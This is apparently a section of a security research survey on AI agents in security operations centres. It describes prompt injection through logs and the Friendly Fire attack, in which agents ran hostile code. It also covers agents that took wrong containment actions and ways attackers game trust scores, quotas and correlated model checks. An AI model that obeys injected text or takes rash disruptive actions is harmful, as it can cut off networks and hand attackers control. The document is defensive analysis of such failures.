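| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.8% | 15.6% | 18% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 19.4% | 0% |

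Sonnet 4.6's zero is less reassuring beside its other figures. It issued dangerous commands of its own in 19.4% of trials with hostile logs and in none with harmless ones, so the planted text apparently influenced it. Opus 4.6 issued them about as often with harmless logs, which suggests a general readiness to make repairs. Llama 3.3 would be a hazard without any attacker. (Shah identified dangerous commands with search patterns that nobody had validated, so all these rates are rough.)

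Models sometimes issued dangerous commands even after detecting the attack. Opus 4.6 flagged hostile text in 80% of trials but still issued dangerous commands in some of those trials. Gemini 2.5 Pro once removed a suspicious web address from a planted command and then tried to run the rest, which would have changed a setting on a production system.

When Shah told the models to investigate but not fix anything, every model except Llama ran the planted command in less than 2% of trials. Commercial filters helped much less. Microsoft's caught one of the 32 hostile texts and Google's caught none, although both recognised the same texts when they were not in a log. Google replied that bypasses of its safety filters were outside its bug bounty programme.

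An agent can also do harm by acting too readily. *OpenSec* (Barnes, 2026) simulates intrusions that progress from a phishing email towards data theft while an AI agent has 15 steps to respond. The agent can search logs, read emails and alerts, isolate a computer, block a site or reset an account. GPT-5.2 took containment action in all 40 runs, starting at about the fourth step, and took at least one wrong action in 82.5% of them.

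Every run contained a real attack, which GPT-5.2 correctly identified, so the 82.5% that Barnes calls a false-positive rate isn't a false-alarm rate in the usual sense. The model took about 0.43 wrong containment actions for each correct one, so roughly 30% were wrong. That is still far too many if each wrong action disconnects a working server or locks out an employee.

*Frontier Security Agents Lack Restraint* (Barnes, 2026) extends the test to eight models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 took a wrong action in only 45% of runs, but it took no containment action in 15 of its 40 runs, and the attacker reached the data-theft stage in all 15. A ranking by wrong actions alone would therefore favour an agent that did nothing. Checking evidence first was not enough to prevent wrong actions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 checked trusted evidence about its target before 72.2% of its actions, more often than any other model,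 yet took a wrong action in 92.5% of runs.

It is unclear how much of this behaviour the hostile text caused. GPT-5.2 repeatedly blocked harmless billing and personnel sites, which looks more like a habit from training than a reaction to that text. But every scenario contained hostile text, so there is no comparison without it. The settings OpenSec (2026) publishes with its leaderboard also limited the models to short outputs and did not request extra reasoning. Agents allowed to reason for longer might do better.

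### Code reviewers that ran the code

A coding agent that checks software for security holes can often run any command on its user's computer. In July 2026, the AI Now Institute, a US research organisation, published Friendly Fire, an attack on such agents. Its researchers, Boyan Milanov and Heidy Khlaaf, added files to an open-source library to make a hostile program look like a routine part of a security review. When they asked an agent to review the library, the agent ran the program.

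The attack worked on Anthropic's Claude Code with three models (Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8) and on OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5. According to The Hacker News (2026), both were standard installations with an optional mode switched on, in which a classifier approves commands it judges safe and the agent asks the user only about the rest. The program ran directly on the computer, without a sandbox (an isolated area that limits what a program can reach). A sandbox would have helped, though Claude Code's own sandbox has had flaws this year that let programs escape.

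The researchers wrote the hostile text for Sonnet 4.6 and used it unchanged on the other models. In some runs, the newer models detected that the program didn't match its supposed source code but ran it anyway. The harm didn't depend on the agent's final verdict, because an agent that went on to report the library as malicious would already have run the attacker's program.

This laboratory demonstration shows that the attack can work, but not how often it does. No real attackers are known to have used it. Milanov and Khlaaf told both companies about the finding, although it falls outside the companies' disclosure policies. Neither company had answered a request for comment when ITPro published *The agents you use to beef up cybersecurity could be turned against*.

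The AI Now Institute argues that no change to the model can fix the flaw, and advises against using such agents for cyber defence at all. Eljan Mahammadli of the AI company Polygraf AI agrees that changing the model can't fix it, but disagrees with the advice. In Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic and OpenAI Security Tools Could Fuel Cyber-Attacks, Researchers Warn*, he blames designs that give one process untrusted data, the power to run commands and access to sensitive systems, with only a classifier as a safeguard. The experiment supports this narrower conclusion better, because it didn't test agents that separate these three things.

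### A closed list of actions

An instruction to be careful is a weak control, because text that manipulates the model may also cause it to ignore the instruction. *Sleeper Channels and Provenance Gates* (2026) therefore places the control in separate software that checks every significant action and refuses any kind of action not on its list. The paper cites attacks that beat defences inside the prompt at least 90% of the time, but notes that these attacks had a different aim and are only supporting evidence.

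Koutidis, Kekatos and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy*, describe a system in which the model never writes a command. It works in three steps:

1. The model chooses one of six kinds of action, such as blocking an address, stopping a process or disabling an account, and names a target.
2. Other software checks that the target has the right format and inserts it into a command that engineers wrote in advance.
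3. The software checks the finished command for forbidden programs and characters before it runs.

This would rule out many of the commands in Shah's test, which changed access rights or downloaded programs. It wouldn't protect the gateway in the example, because blocking an address is on the list and the gateway's address has the right format.

Koutidis and colleagues sent their system 54 alerts from three simulated attacks, and the model proposed 41 actions. In the password-guessing attack, it made 36 correct requests to block the attacker's address. In the second attack, it tried to stop a malicious process but gave the target in the wrong format, which the software would have rejected. In the third, it should have disabled a stolen account but instead made four requests to block the attacker's address.

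The researchers attribute the last error to a drift towards the most prominent field in the log. The error was harmless because the address belonged to the attacker. But attackers can influence what is prominent in a log, and the gateway's address would have passed the same checks. None of the 41 actions ran, because the researchers had set the system to wait for a person's approval, so the test doesn't show how the system performs when it acts alone.

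Their system also filters the text that reaches the model. The filter caught 94.5% of 200 hostile texts, compared with 25% for the model alone, and wrongly blocked one of 1,000 normal log lines. Filtering raised the median time per request from 0.3 to 14 seconds. A forged alarm may contain only a false record of failed logins, so a filter that looks for injected instructions would miss it.

### Where the target comes from

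Nguyen's defence also requires every detail of an order to come from a trusted field that software has labelled with its source, never from the model's own reasoning about the text. For example, an order could target the address that a firewall records for a connection, but not an address that someone typed into a username box.

This rule protects the gateway if the false address came from text the intruder wrote. It does not help if the intruder's traffic passed through the gateway and the firewall recorded the gateway's address as the source, as happens when many computers share one address. The field is then accurate and trusted, but blocking that address still cuts off the office.

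Addington's Agent-Lock system gives each source a trust score and refuses high-impact actions that rely on evidence from a low-scoring source, such as the user agent in a web request. In ten test cases with injected text, eight attacks succeeded without this check and none succeeded with it.

Such a check works only if software outside the model records the source. In Addington's sample code, the check looks up the first source named in the model's own request, so a fooled model could name a trusted one. Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, recommend that the software around the model label data whenever a tool returns it, and keep its records where the agent can't change them. They cite an experiment in which one planted line defeated a simple provenance check in most of the runs the check would otherwise have flagged. Linking each result to the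 tool call that produced it fixed this weakness.

Labels that limit what a source can authorise can also disappear when an agent condenses its notes. In one experiment, 48 of 49 combinations of model and memory system kept a claim but lost those limits. Storing a label with each note prevented the resulting unauthorised actions.

Agent-Lock updates its trust scores after each incident. If $\tau_t$ is a source's current score, the new score is

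$$\tau_{t+1} = (1-\eta)\,\tau_t + \eta\, g_t$$

where $g_t$ is 1 if relying on the source led to a good outcome and 0 if it led to a bad one, and $\eta$ sets the speed of change. Suppose a source starts at 0.5, the threshold is 0.8 and $\eta$ is 0.1. Nine good outcomes in a row raise the score to 0.81. An intruder who controls the source could supply accurate evidence about nine minor incidents and then send a forged alarm, much as an intruder can slowly raise a detector's baseline. Addington proves that a bad outcome never widens the set of permitted actions, but a good one can.

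### How many machines one decision can reach

Both designs limit how much an agent can do in a given time. Koutidis and colleagues cap the number of actions in each cycle and impose a waiting period before the same rule can act on the same target again. Agent-Lock sets quotas for each machine and account, and calls in a person if the agent takes more than three medium-risk actions within a minute. An intruder who knew this rule could keep the agent at three such actions a minute, or 180 an hour, so the rule also needs a longer-term quota.

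The quota's effect also depends on what it counts. Blocking the gateway takes one order but affects 300 computers, so a limit of ten affected computers an hour would prevent it, but a limit of ten orders an hour would not. An intruder might also use up the quota with false alarms before starting the real attack. If the system then refuses further actions, the attack continues, and if it refers them to people, the response slows down.

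Agent-Lock also has a rule to prevent outages like the one in the example. It predicts the effect of a series of actions and blocks any series that would cut off the company's monitoring or login systems. This could protect the gateway if the system's dependency map is correct. The rule is untested because Addington's experiments covered only the checks on individual plans.

### Approval for critical machines

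Some machines need stricter protection because a mistake there costs more. Suppose an alarm is true with probability $p$, acting on a true alarm prevents damage $D$, and acting on a false one causes damage $H$. Acting is worthwhile on average only if $pD > (1-p)H$, which means

$$p > \frac{H}{D+H}$$

Suppose an attack would lose the organisation 50 hours of work. If isolating one laptop on a false alarm would lose one hour, the agent should act whenever $p$, the probability that the attack is real, is above about 2%. If the agent would have to block the gateway, losing 300 hours on a false alarm, $p$ must be above about 86%. But a forged alarm can raise the agent's estimate of $p$ well above 86% when there is no attack, so requiring high confidence isn't enough.

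Agent-Lock therefore ignores the agent's confidence for the most critical machines, such as those that control logins, and always refuses to isolate them or shut them down. Addington offers a proof that no action can disrupt such a machine, under three assumptions:

- The register of critical machines is correct.
- The security tools do exactly what Agent-Lock orders, with no unexpected side effects.
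- The attacker can alter at most one log record per decision, and can't change the register or Agent-Lock's code.

The proof would hold even if the attacker could alter any number of log records, rather than just one, because the rule compares the target with the register and doesn't use the logs.

The other assumptions are harder to meet. Agent-Lock copies the register from the company's inventory every hour and may cache entries for another hour, so some could be almost two hours out of date. An order to shut down a storage server could also disable a login server that depends on it but isn't named in the order. The paper's examples of disruptive actions don't include blocking an address, so a company would have to add that action for the rule to cover the gateway.

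Agent-Lock treats any machine missing from the register as critical. This protects a new server that nobody has listed yet, but it also protects an intruder's unlisted laptop, which the agent can't isolate without help from a person.

Addington compared Agent-Lock with the same kind of agent without safeguards, using GPT-4 and 50 synthetic incidents with five runs each.

| Measure | No safeguards | Format check only | Agent-Lock |
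|---|---|---|---|
| Correct action taken, 20 real threats | 98% | 96% | 94% |
| Wrong or destructive action, 15 harmless anomalies | 14% | 10% | 0% |
| Wrong or destructive action, 15 injections and forged alarms | 22% | 18% | 0% |

The safeguards seem to cause few missed responses. But the results don't fit well with the provenance test, where eight of ten injections succeeded with only the provenance check off. Eight failures would be 53% of the 15 cases in the last row, yet the agent with no safeguards failed in only 22%. The paper doesn't explain the difference.

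People have to decide the cases that these rules refer to them. The AI Now Institute doubts that this works under time pressure, because people grow tired of approval requests and stop examining them. Cyber Security News (2026) cites an Anthropic figure that users approve 93% of Claude Code's permission requests. Most of those requests may be harmless, so the figure alone doesn't show carelessness. If a person sees only the model's summary, the text that fooled the model can mislead them too, so the request should show the original records and the number of machines the action would affect.

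An approval should also cover only the action the person saw. The gate in *Sleeper Channels and Provenance Gates* rejects an approval that has expired or doesn't match the exact action, so an attacker can't use an approval for blocking one address to block another.

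## Why defensive layers fail together

Approval by a person is usually one safeguard among several. An intruder may also have to get past a malware classifier, a network detector and a triage assistant. The argument for adding such layers has three premises:

1. Each layer catches a good share of attacks.
2. An attack succeeds only if every layer misses it.
3. A miss by one layer doesn't make a miss by another more likely.

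If all three conditions hold, the miss rates multiply. Three layers that each miss 10% of attacks together miss 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%. But more layers also produce more false alarms. Three independent layers that each flag 1% of normal events together flag about 3%.

Most of the benefit depends on the third premise, independence. Without it, the joint miss rate could be anywhere from zero, if no attack got past all three layers, to 10%, if all three missed the same attacks. Testing each layer separately doesn't show where in this range the joint miss rate falls.

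### The arithmetic of a shared input

A common-cause failure is the failure of several safeguards at once because they share something that broke. Suppose all the layers read the same logs, and attackers falsify those logs in a share $c$ of attacks, which makes every layer fail. In the remaining attacks, each of the $n$ layers independently misses a share $m$. The joint miss rate is then

$$P(\text{all miss}) = c + (1-c)\,m^n$$

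The table uses $m = 10\%$ and $c = 2\%$.

| Number of layers | Joint miss rate if independent | Joint miss rate with shared logs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 11.8% |
| 2 | 1% | 2.98% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 2.10% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 2.01% |

A fourth layer that reads the same logs hardly helps, because the joint miss rate cannot fall below 2%. Protecting the logs well enough to halve $c$ would cut the joint miss rate for three layers to about 1.1%.

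Testing the layers separately would hide the problem. Each layer would miss 11.8% of attacks, and someone who multiplied the three rates would expect all three to miss 0.16% of attacks, about a thirteenth of the true rate.

The 2% is also an average over many attackers. An intruder who controls the logs can falsify them every time, so all the layers fail every time against that intruder.

Layers can fail together even when they share nothing, because some attacks are hard for every detector. Suppose each layer misses 5% of easy attacks and 55% of hard ones, and one attack in ten is hard. Each layer then misses 10% of attacks overall. If their misses were independent, all three layers would miss the same attack 0.1% of the time, but here they do so 1.7% of the time. Attackers who can practise against similar products will choose the hard attacks.

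### What layers commonly share

Organisations often add a layer by buying a detector from a second company. Whether it fails independently of the first depends on what the two detectors have in common.

| Shared component | How several layers can fail at once | Would another company's detector help? |
|---|---|---|
| Log collector | An intruder deletes records before any detector receives them | No, if it reads from the same collector |
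| Clock | Wrong times separate related events, so no detector connects them | No, if it relies on the same timestamps |
| Administrator account | One stolen password lets an intruder switch off every detector the account manages | Only if a different account manages it |
| Supplier | One bad update reaches all of the supplier's products | Yes, unless both companies use the same component |
| Base model | Text that misleads the model may mislead every assistant that uses it | Only if it uses a different model |
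| Training set | Mislabelled attacks look harmless to every detector trained on them | Only if its developers used other data |

The first three belong to the customer's own network, so using a new supplier does not remove them. The last two are hard for a customer to check, since a product's description may not name its base model or training data.

### Several detectors or several sources

A company can run several detectors on one source of data, or one detector on several sources. Each arrangement protects against a different kind of attack.

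If a company has three detectors that all read from one log collector, an intruder who controls the collector can remove the lines that record the break-in, and all three detectors will receive logs that look normal. A second company has only one detector, but it reads the collector's logs, a direct copy of the network traffic, and records that each computer sends over a separate connection. The same deletion there leaves evidence of the break-in in the other two sources.

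The second company is worse off if the intruder targets the detector. A program disguised to fool that detector gets past the second company's defences, whereas the first company has two more chances to catch it.

Suppose three detectors share one log collector, while a single detector draws on that collector and two other sources. Each detector misses 10% of attacks when its data are sound. When the collector's logs are false, the three detectors miss every attack and the single detector misses 20%. If intruders compromise the collector in 2% of attacks, the three detectors together miss 2.1% of attacks and the single detector misses 10.2%. The two designs perform equally when the collector is compromised in about 11% of attacks. Adding detectors therefore helps more against crude attacks, while adding sources helps more against an intruder who is already inside the network.

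The sources have to stay separate until they reach the detector. If the traffic records and the computers' own records also pass through the collector, an intruder there can alter all three sources.

### Checking one source against another

Cross-checking is the usual reply to the problem of shared inputs. An intruder who falsifies one source should create a conflict with the others. Bilal and colleagues propose a test for this that compares metrics (numbers such as requests per minute), traces (records of a request's path through a system) and logs. Software extracts comparable features $\phi_m$, $\phi_t$ and $\phi_\ell$ from the three sources and accepts them as consistent if

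$$d(\phi_m, \phi_t, \phi_\ell) \le \delta$$

where $d$ measures their disagreement and $\delta$ is the most that the defender will tolerate. The defender sets $\delta$ using clean data, before any test with attacks.

For example, the metrics and traces might both show 1,400 requests to a web server in one minute, while the logs show only 1,000. If $d$ is the largest gap divided by the highest count, it is about 29%. This exceeds a $\delta$ of 5%, so the sources fail the test. An AI agent should then look for more confirmation or be given less freedom to act. Bilal and colleagues recommend a design in which software outside the model blocks any change to the system unless the evidence has passed an integrity check.

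Passing the test doesn't show that the sources are true. Bilal and colleagues warn that correlated sensors may agree and still be wrong. If one program on the web server produces the metrics, the traces and the logs, an intruder who controls that program can make all three show 1,000. Cross-checking has the same weakness as layered detection, because both need something that the attacker doesn't control. (The limits on how many sensors may be dishonest, described earlier, apply here too.)

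A tolerance also leaves room for small deletions. An intruder who removes 60 of the 1,400 log lines changes the count by only about 4%, which is within the tolerance, yet those lines may record the whole attack. Matching individual requests across the sources would be stricter than comparing totals, but it would cause more false alarms because real systems lose records all the time. An intruder could also create disagreements on purpose so that a strict test keeps removing the agent's authority to act.

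### HunterAgent with a forged or thinned source

*HunterAgent* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, May 2026) tests what happens to a system that matches individual records when an attacker interferes with one of them. The system starts from an alert and reconstructs the intruder's earlier steps, even if some logs are missing. A language model suggests the missing steps. Ordinary software then looks for a surviving record that confirms each one, such as a network connection with the right addresses and ports at the right time.

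If no record confirms a step, HunterAgent marks it as a lead instead of a fact and gives it a penalty based on how unusual it would be. When a reconstruction's total penalty passes a limit, the system stops and reports that it has too little evidence. The researchers set the limit using the total penalties for reconstructions of harmless events with one step removed.

The tests used records from 32 Windows computers and 11 staged intrusions, and assumed attackers who knew how the system worked. In the table, precision is the share of reconstructed steps that happened, recall is the share of real steps the system found, and F1 combines the two. Every row starts from logs already missing 30% of the targeted records.

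| Further interference | Precision | Recall | F1 | Investigations stopped for lack of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.4% | 81.5% | 85.7% | 15.3% |
| Forged network records, 5% of the total | 81.7% | 80.4% | 81.0% | 17.1% |
| 10% of process records dropped | 88.2% | 76.9% | 82.2% | 22.4% |
| 30% of process records dropped | 84.5% | 65.7% | 73.9% | 41.0% |
| 50% of process records dropped | 80.8% | 47.2% | 59.6% | 68.5% |
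| Forged network records and 30% dropped | 76.1% | 60.4% | 67.3% | 49.2% |

Forging records mostly made the system accept steps that never happened, while deleting them mostly made it miss real ones. This is because the system needs only one matching record to confirm a step. It can still confirm a real step if any record of it survives, but a single forged record can confirm a false one. If the system required two matching records from separate sources, an intruder would have to forge both, but the system would miss more real steps when records were missing.

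The option to stop is valuable. With half of the process records gone, HunterAgent stopped most investigations before finishing them, but about 81% of the steps it reported were correct. On the same data, before the further interference, 62.3% of the reconstructions by an AI agent with equivalent search tools but without HunterAgent's checks contained an impossible event, compared with 7.0% of HunterAgent's. However, stopping leaves the attack unexplained, so deleting records greatly helps an intruder who only wants to avoid being traced.

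These results assume, as Zhao and colleagues state, that at least one relevant source survives outside the attacker's control. An intruder with full control of a computer's operating system could erase all of that computer's records. HunterAgent should then stop, but it can't recover what happened. The origin of the network records in the forgery test is also unclear, because the paper's description of this dataset mentions only two kinds of Windows event record.

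### A second AI that checks the first

How much protection a second AI adds by checking the first one's verdict depends on why that verdict was wrong. If the first AI reasoned badly from true logs, the second may well notice. The challenging agent in the system by Tsegai and colleagues probably helped in this way, even though it used the same model as the agent it checked. If the logs were false, the second AI receives the same false logs and has no better basis for a verdict.

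*Explainable Autonomous Cyber Defense using Adversarial Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Goel and Ahmad, 2026) describes a system with two learned policies, or rules for choosing the next action. The first proposes actions to stop threats, and the second, which is more cautious, challenges those proposals. How much they disagree helps determine whether the system acts alone or refers the case to a person.

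Zhang, Goel and Ahmad recognise that several agents can reinforce one another's mistaken account of an attack. To prevent this, both policies must follow a map of permitted steps, which can require them to gather evidence before any disruptive action. But the system derives that map from a causal model learned from past telemetry. If an intruder falsified the telemetry, both policies may follow the same wrong map, and their agreement would then keep the case from reaching a person.

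On recorded traffic from internet-connected devices, the system had a false-alarm rate of 1.8%, compared with 8.4% to 11.2% for three earlier systems. This is a good result for detection, but it does not measure how often the second policy corrects an error that both policies could have made.

### How often models make the same mistake

Researchers have measured shared errors between language models mostly on exam questions and similar tasks. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% expected if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On a separate leaderboard with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%.

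Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Kim and colleagues also used some models to grade other models' answers. The graders overrated models less accurate than themselves, because a grader marks a wrong answer as right when it would have made the same mistake. An AI that checks another's security verdicts could fail in the same way.

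Majority voting doesn't necessarily stop models from failing together. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one of the 15 answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but the others often outvoted it. In *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024), all 37 models gave wrong answers to the same 160 questions, out of more than 12,000.

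A standard formula from survey statistics turns correlation into an effective number of votes. For $n$ models whose errors have an average correlation $\rho$,

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

This equals $n$ when the errors are uncorrelated and never exceeds $1/\rho$, however many models vote. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The correlation between their errors was 0.39, so the nine votes were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones, and adding more similar models could not raise that above about 2.6.

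All nine models gave the same answer to 319 of the 1,000 items, and they were wrong on about one in eleven of those. Nine independent voters of similar accuracy would almost never all give the same wrong answer. Better ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and the accuracy of independent voters. However, Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer and deliberately included items on which people disagreed, so some of the "errors" are debatable.

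### Similar models and different ones

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested newer models, so its measurements are the most relevant for a defender in 2026. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which come from three different companies, had to choose the better of two responses to a prompt. They were right between 91% and 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, and they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would.

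Errors were much less correlated, at 0.07, between frontier models and small open models, which were right only about 66% of the time. A rough calculation shows what each kind of second opinion is worth. If two judges have error rates $m_1$ and $m_2$, then

$$P(\text{both wrong}) = m_1 m_2 + \rho\sqrt{m_1(1-m_1)\,m_2(1-m_2)}$$

The table starts with a first judge that is wrong 8% of the time and assumes that a person reviews every disagreement.

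| Second judge | Both wrong, so nobody notices | Disagreements for a person to review |
|---|---|---|
| Another frontier model, correlation 0.56 | 4.8% | 6.5% |
| A small open model, correlation 0.07 | 3.6% | 35% |
| An equally accurate and independent judge | 0.6% | 15% |

The small model leaves fewer errors unnoticed even though it is wrong four times as often, but it sends more than a third of all cases to a person, which would be unworkable in a SOC with tens of thousands of alerts a day. The independent judge in the last row would be far better than either, but the frontier models in this study were far from independent.

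The correlation of 0.56 may be an overestimate. When the answer key is wrong, every judge that answers correctly appears to make the same error. Hossain and colleagues tested this by randomly changing up to 10% of the reference answers, and the correlation rose only from 0.208 to 0.226. But their ten judges were based on small open models, which make many errors of their own, and key errors inflate the correlation more when judges are accurate. If 3% of the answers in a key were wrong, two independent judges with a true error rate of 5% would appear to have a correlation of about 0.33.

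### What this means for a defence

None of these studies used security alerts, so a defender can't use their correlations of 0.39 or 0.56 in calculations about missed attacks. The studies do give good reason not to multiply the miss rates of two AI checks or treat agreement between models as strong evidence by itself.

These studies also measured errors on questions that were not written to deceive a model. Deception could make shared errors rarer or more common. Models differed widely in Shah's tests, which suggests that a second model could help, but the Friendly Fire attack worked unchanged on models from two companies.

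Hossain and colleagues found that when errors were concentrated in a small group of judges, the measured average correlation could fall even as majority decisions became less reliable. An attack that works on only some models could have this effect.

A defender can measure the overlap by running both checks on the same known attacks. Suppose each check misses 20 of 200 attacks, and the second catches only 5 of the 20 that the first misses. Together they miss 7.5% of attacks, compared with the 1% expected if their misses were independent. Twenty misses are too few for a precise figure. The test also covers only errors made with sound data, so the defender has to repeat it with one source falsified or switched off to find out whether both checks depend on that source.

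## Designing for the loss of the AI component

When several checks depend on the same compromised source or model, a company may have no working backup. Designers can prevent this by keeping a simpler system underneath the AI and limiting what the AI can do to it.

### Adding alarms and closing them

Suppose a company's rule-based detectors raise 200 alarms a day, and its analysts have time to read 250. The company is choosing between two AI tools. Tool A can only add alarms, while Tool B can also close alarms it judges to be false.

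Let $E$ be the alarms from the old detectors, $M$ the alarms the AI adds and $C$ the alarms it closes. The analysts then receive

$$E \cup M \;\text{ with tool A}, \qquad (E \setminus C) \cup M \;\text{ with tool B}$$

With tool A, every alarm in $E$ reaches the analysts, whatever the AI does. An intruder who takes over the tool can silence it, but the company still has all the alarms it had before it bought the tool. An intruder who takes over tool B can close the one alarm that would have exposed the break-in, which leaves the company worse off than with no AI. (Tool A is only this safe if it has no other access to the old detectors. An administrator account that can switch them off would defeat the purpose.)

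If tool A is compromised, it can still overwhelm the analysts with false alarms. If it adds 10,000 of them and the analysts pick 250 of the 10,200 at random, each genuine alarm has about a 2.5% chance of being read. Separate queues solve most of this problem. The analysts read the 200 alarms that don't come from the AI first and spend any remaining time on the AI's, so a flood wastes only that remaining time.

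But SOCs buy these products mainly to reduce workload, and tool A can't do that. A SOC that gets 20,000 alerts a day and has enough staff to read 1,000 has to close or ignore the other 19,000. If the AI ranks alerts without closing any, the ones nobody reaches still go unread, which has the same effect as closing them.

A SOC that needs tool B can use software outside the AI to send a person a random 2% of the alerts the AI closes. If an intrusion produced $k$ alerts and the AI closed them all, the chance that a person sees at least one is $1 - 0.98^k$. That is 87% for 100 alerts, but only 2% for a single alert. Random checks are therefore likely to expose an AI that closes many real alerts, but will usually miss a single crucial one.

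The company can list crucial types of alert that the AI may never close. One candidate is an alert that someone has disabled a security tool. In November 2026, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) told organisations to watch for this, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Warns of Agentic AI-Fueled Cyberattacks Against Federal Agencies*.

### What a signed log proves

Analysts can reopen a wrongly closed alert only if the records behind it survive. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with five agencies from allied countries, recommends giving AI agents no write access to logs and holding any request to delete logs until a person has reviewed it.

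Cryptography can also reveal whether someone has changed the logs. He and Yu (2026), in *Agent-Native Telemetry*, describe a system in which each machine groups its records into batches and calculates a hash for each one, a short fingerprint that changes if the data change. In simplified form, the fingerprint of batch $B_k$ is

$$h_k = H(h_{k-1},\, B_k)$$

where $H$ is the hash function. The machine signs $h_k$ with its secret key. Because each fingerprint depends on the one before, anyone who alters or removes batch 3 breaks the link to batch 4.

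Deleting the newest batches leaves no broken link, so the collector regularly saves a checkpoint with the latest fingerprint and record number in a separate place (every 1,024 records in He and Yu's example). An intruder may still be able to delete records that arrived after the last checkpoint. The cryptography adds about 0.67 bytes per record in total. The system detected all 500 attempts to tamper with stored data, but these were the kinds of change the cryptography is designed to detect.

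As with the web server's log lines, a signature on a reading shows whose key signed it but not whether the reading is true. He and Yu's guarantee does not cover compromised machines, stolen keys or events that no software recorded.

The chain is still useful after an intruder takes over a machine. If the takeover happens on Friday, the intruder can sign false records from then on, but can't rewrite Thursday's without contradicting a checkpoint stored elsewhere. Investigators can still rely on the older records, provided they date the break-in correctly.

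He and Yu also label every search result as complete, truncated, tampered with or missing records. The labels could help with the empty search results that misled the model in the tests by Tsegai and colleagues, because a model could then tell whether a search found nothing because no records matched or because records were missing. But a badly chosen search can return complete results and still miss the attack.

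### Attestation

Attestation lets a computer prove which software it is running. As the computer starts, a security chip records a fingerprint of each program and signs the list. Another machine then compares the list with the approved versions. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners want AI agents to prove in a similar way that their code is unmodified.

The proof covers only what the chip measured. If the chip measures the detector's program but not its alert threshold, an intruder can raise the threshold and the computer will still pass. A computer may also pass if someone took control of a program after it started. An approved model with a backdoor passes every time, because it is the file the developers approved.

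### Separate measurements and simple trips

Neither signatures nor attestation can settle whether a tank is really full. For that, operators need a second measurement that reaches them by another path, such as a gauge with its own wiring and display. CISA's *Principles for the secure integration of artificial intelligence in operational technology*, which nine agencies published in December 2025, recommends training staff to check an AI's output against vibration or temperature sensors, voltage readings and their own senses. (Operational technology, or OT, means the computers that monitor and run physical equipment, including industrial control systems.)

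The agencies also prefer designs in which the plant pushes data to the AI and the AI has no standing connection into the plant. An intruder who takes over the AI then has no direct route to the pumps. This restriction doesn't protect the AI from false data, which the plant can still send it.

A safety trip acts without any AI. For example, a float switch can cut the power to a pump when the water in a tank reaches a set mark. It works the same way whether an attack, a fault or a mistake raised the water, so it avoids the hard problem of telling an attack from normal operation. But it protects only against the danger its designer had in mind. The learned attacker in *Baiting AI*, which tried to wear out equipment and spoil a mixture, might never have crossed such a limit.

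Office networks can use honeytokens in a similar way. A honeytoken is a decoy, such as a password or file, that no legitimate user has reason to touch, so its use almost always means trouble. The UK's NCSC recommended them in November 2026 as an early warning of attacks by AI agents, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools*. Honeytokens need no training data, and poisoning the main detector doesn't affect them.

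### Triton and the last layer

The 2017 Triton malware is a hard test of the idea of an independent last layer. Its target, a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia, had safety controllers that were separate from its ordinary control system and designed to shut the process down if it became dangerous.

The security company FireEye reported in December 2017 that attackers had reached a workstation used to program these controllers and tried to reprogram them. The processors inside a safety controller check one another's code. When that check failed, the controllers shut the plant down, which led to the investigation. FireEye concluded with moderate confidence that the attackers had triggered the shutdown by accident while preparing to cause physical damage. A US indictment unsealed in 2022 attributes two emergency shutdowns to the malware.

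The safety layer had its own controllers, but intruders could reach them from another computer. Staff had also left a physical key switch in the position that allows reprogramming. Engineers certify controllers of this class to fail fewer than one in 1,000 times that the plant needs them. That figure covers faults, and it no longer applies once an intruder can rewrite the program, because the intruder can then make the layer fail while attacking the main controls.

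The shutdown is some evidence for fail-closed design, since it worked against malware the designers had probably never imagined. It is weak evidence that the layer would have stopped a more careful attacker. A mechanical relief valve would have been a stronger last layer against this attack because it has no program to change, though a valve cannot vent every chemical hazard.

CISA and its partners conclude that LLMs "almost certainly" should not make safety decisions in OT. Their stated reason is that LLMs are unreliable and can invent information. There is also a security reason, because an AI system with permission to adjust safety controllers would give attackers another path to them, like the one the Triton attackers used.

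### Stopping or carrying on

Triton's target could shut down safely, but other organisations can't always accept a shutdown when they lose a safeguard. Whether it is better to stop or keep running may also differ between parts of the same system.

| System | If it fails open | If it fails closed | A reasonable compromise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email filter | Malicious messages reach staff | All mail waits | Deliver plain text, hold links and attachments |
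| Hospital network | An intruder can keep moving between machines | Staff lose patient records and test results | Cut outside connections, keep clinical systems linked |
| Chemical plant | The process runs with no check for tampering | A sudden stop may itself be dangerous | Keep ordinary controls and safety trips running, and stop in a planned order if they are in doubt |

In the chemical plant, the safe position when the signal is lost depends on the valve. A valve that feeds in a reactive chemical should usually shut, but a cooling-water valve should usually open, because the reaction may go on producing heat. Rik Ferguson of the security company Forescout warns in Professional Security's *Cyber Shield comments* that in medical and industrial systems the wrong defensive action can be as disruptive as the attack.

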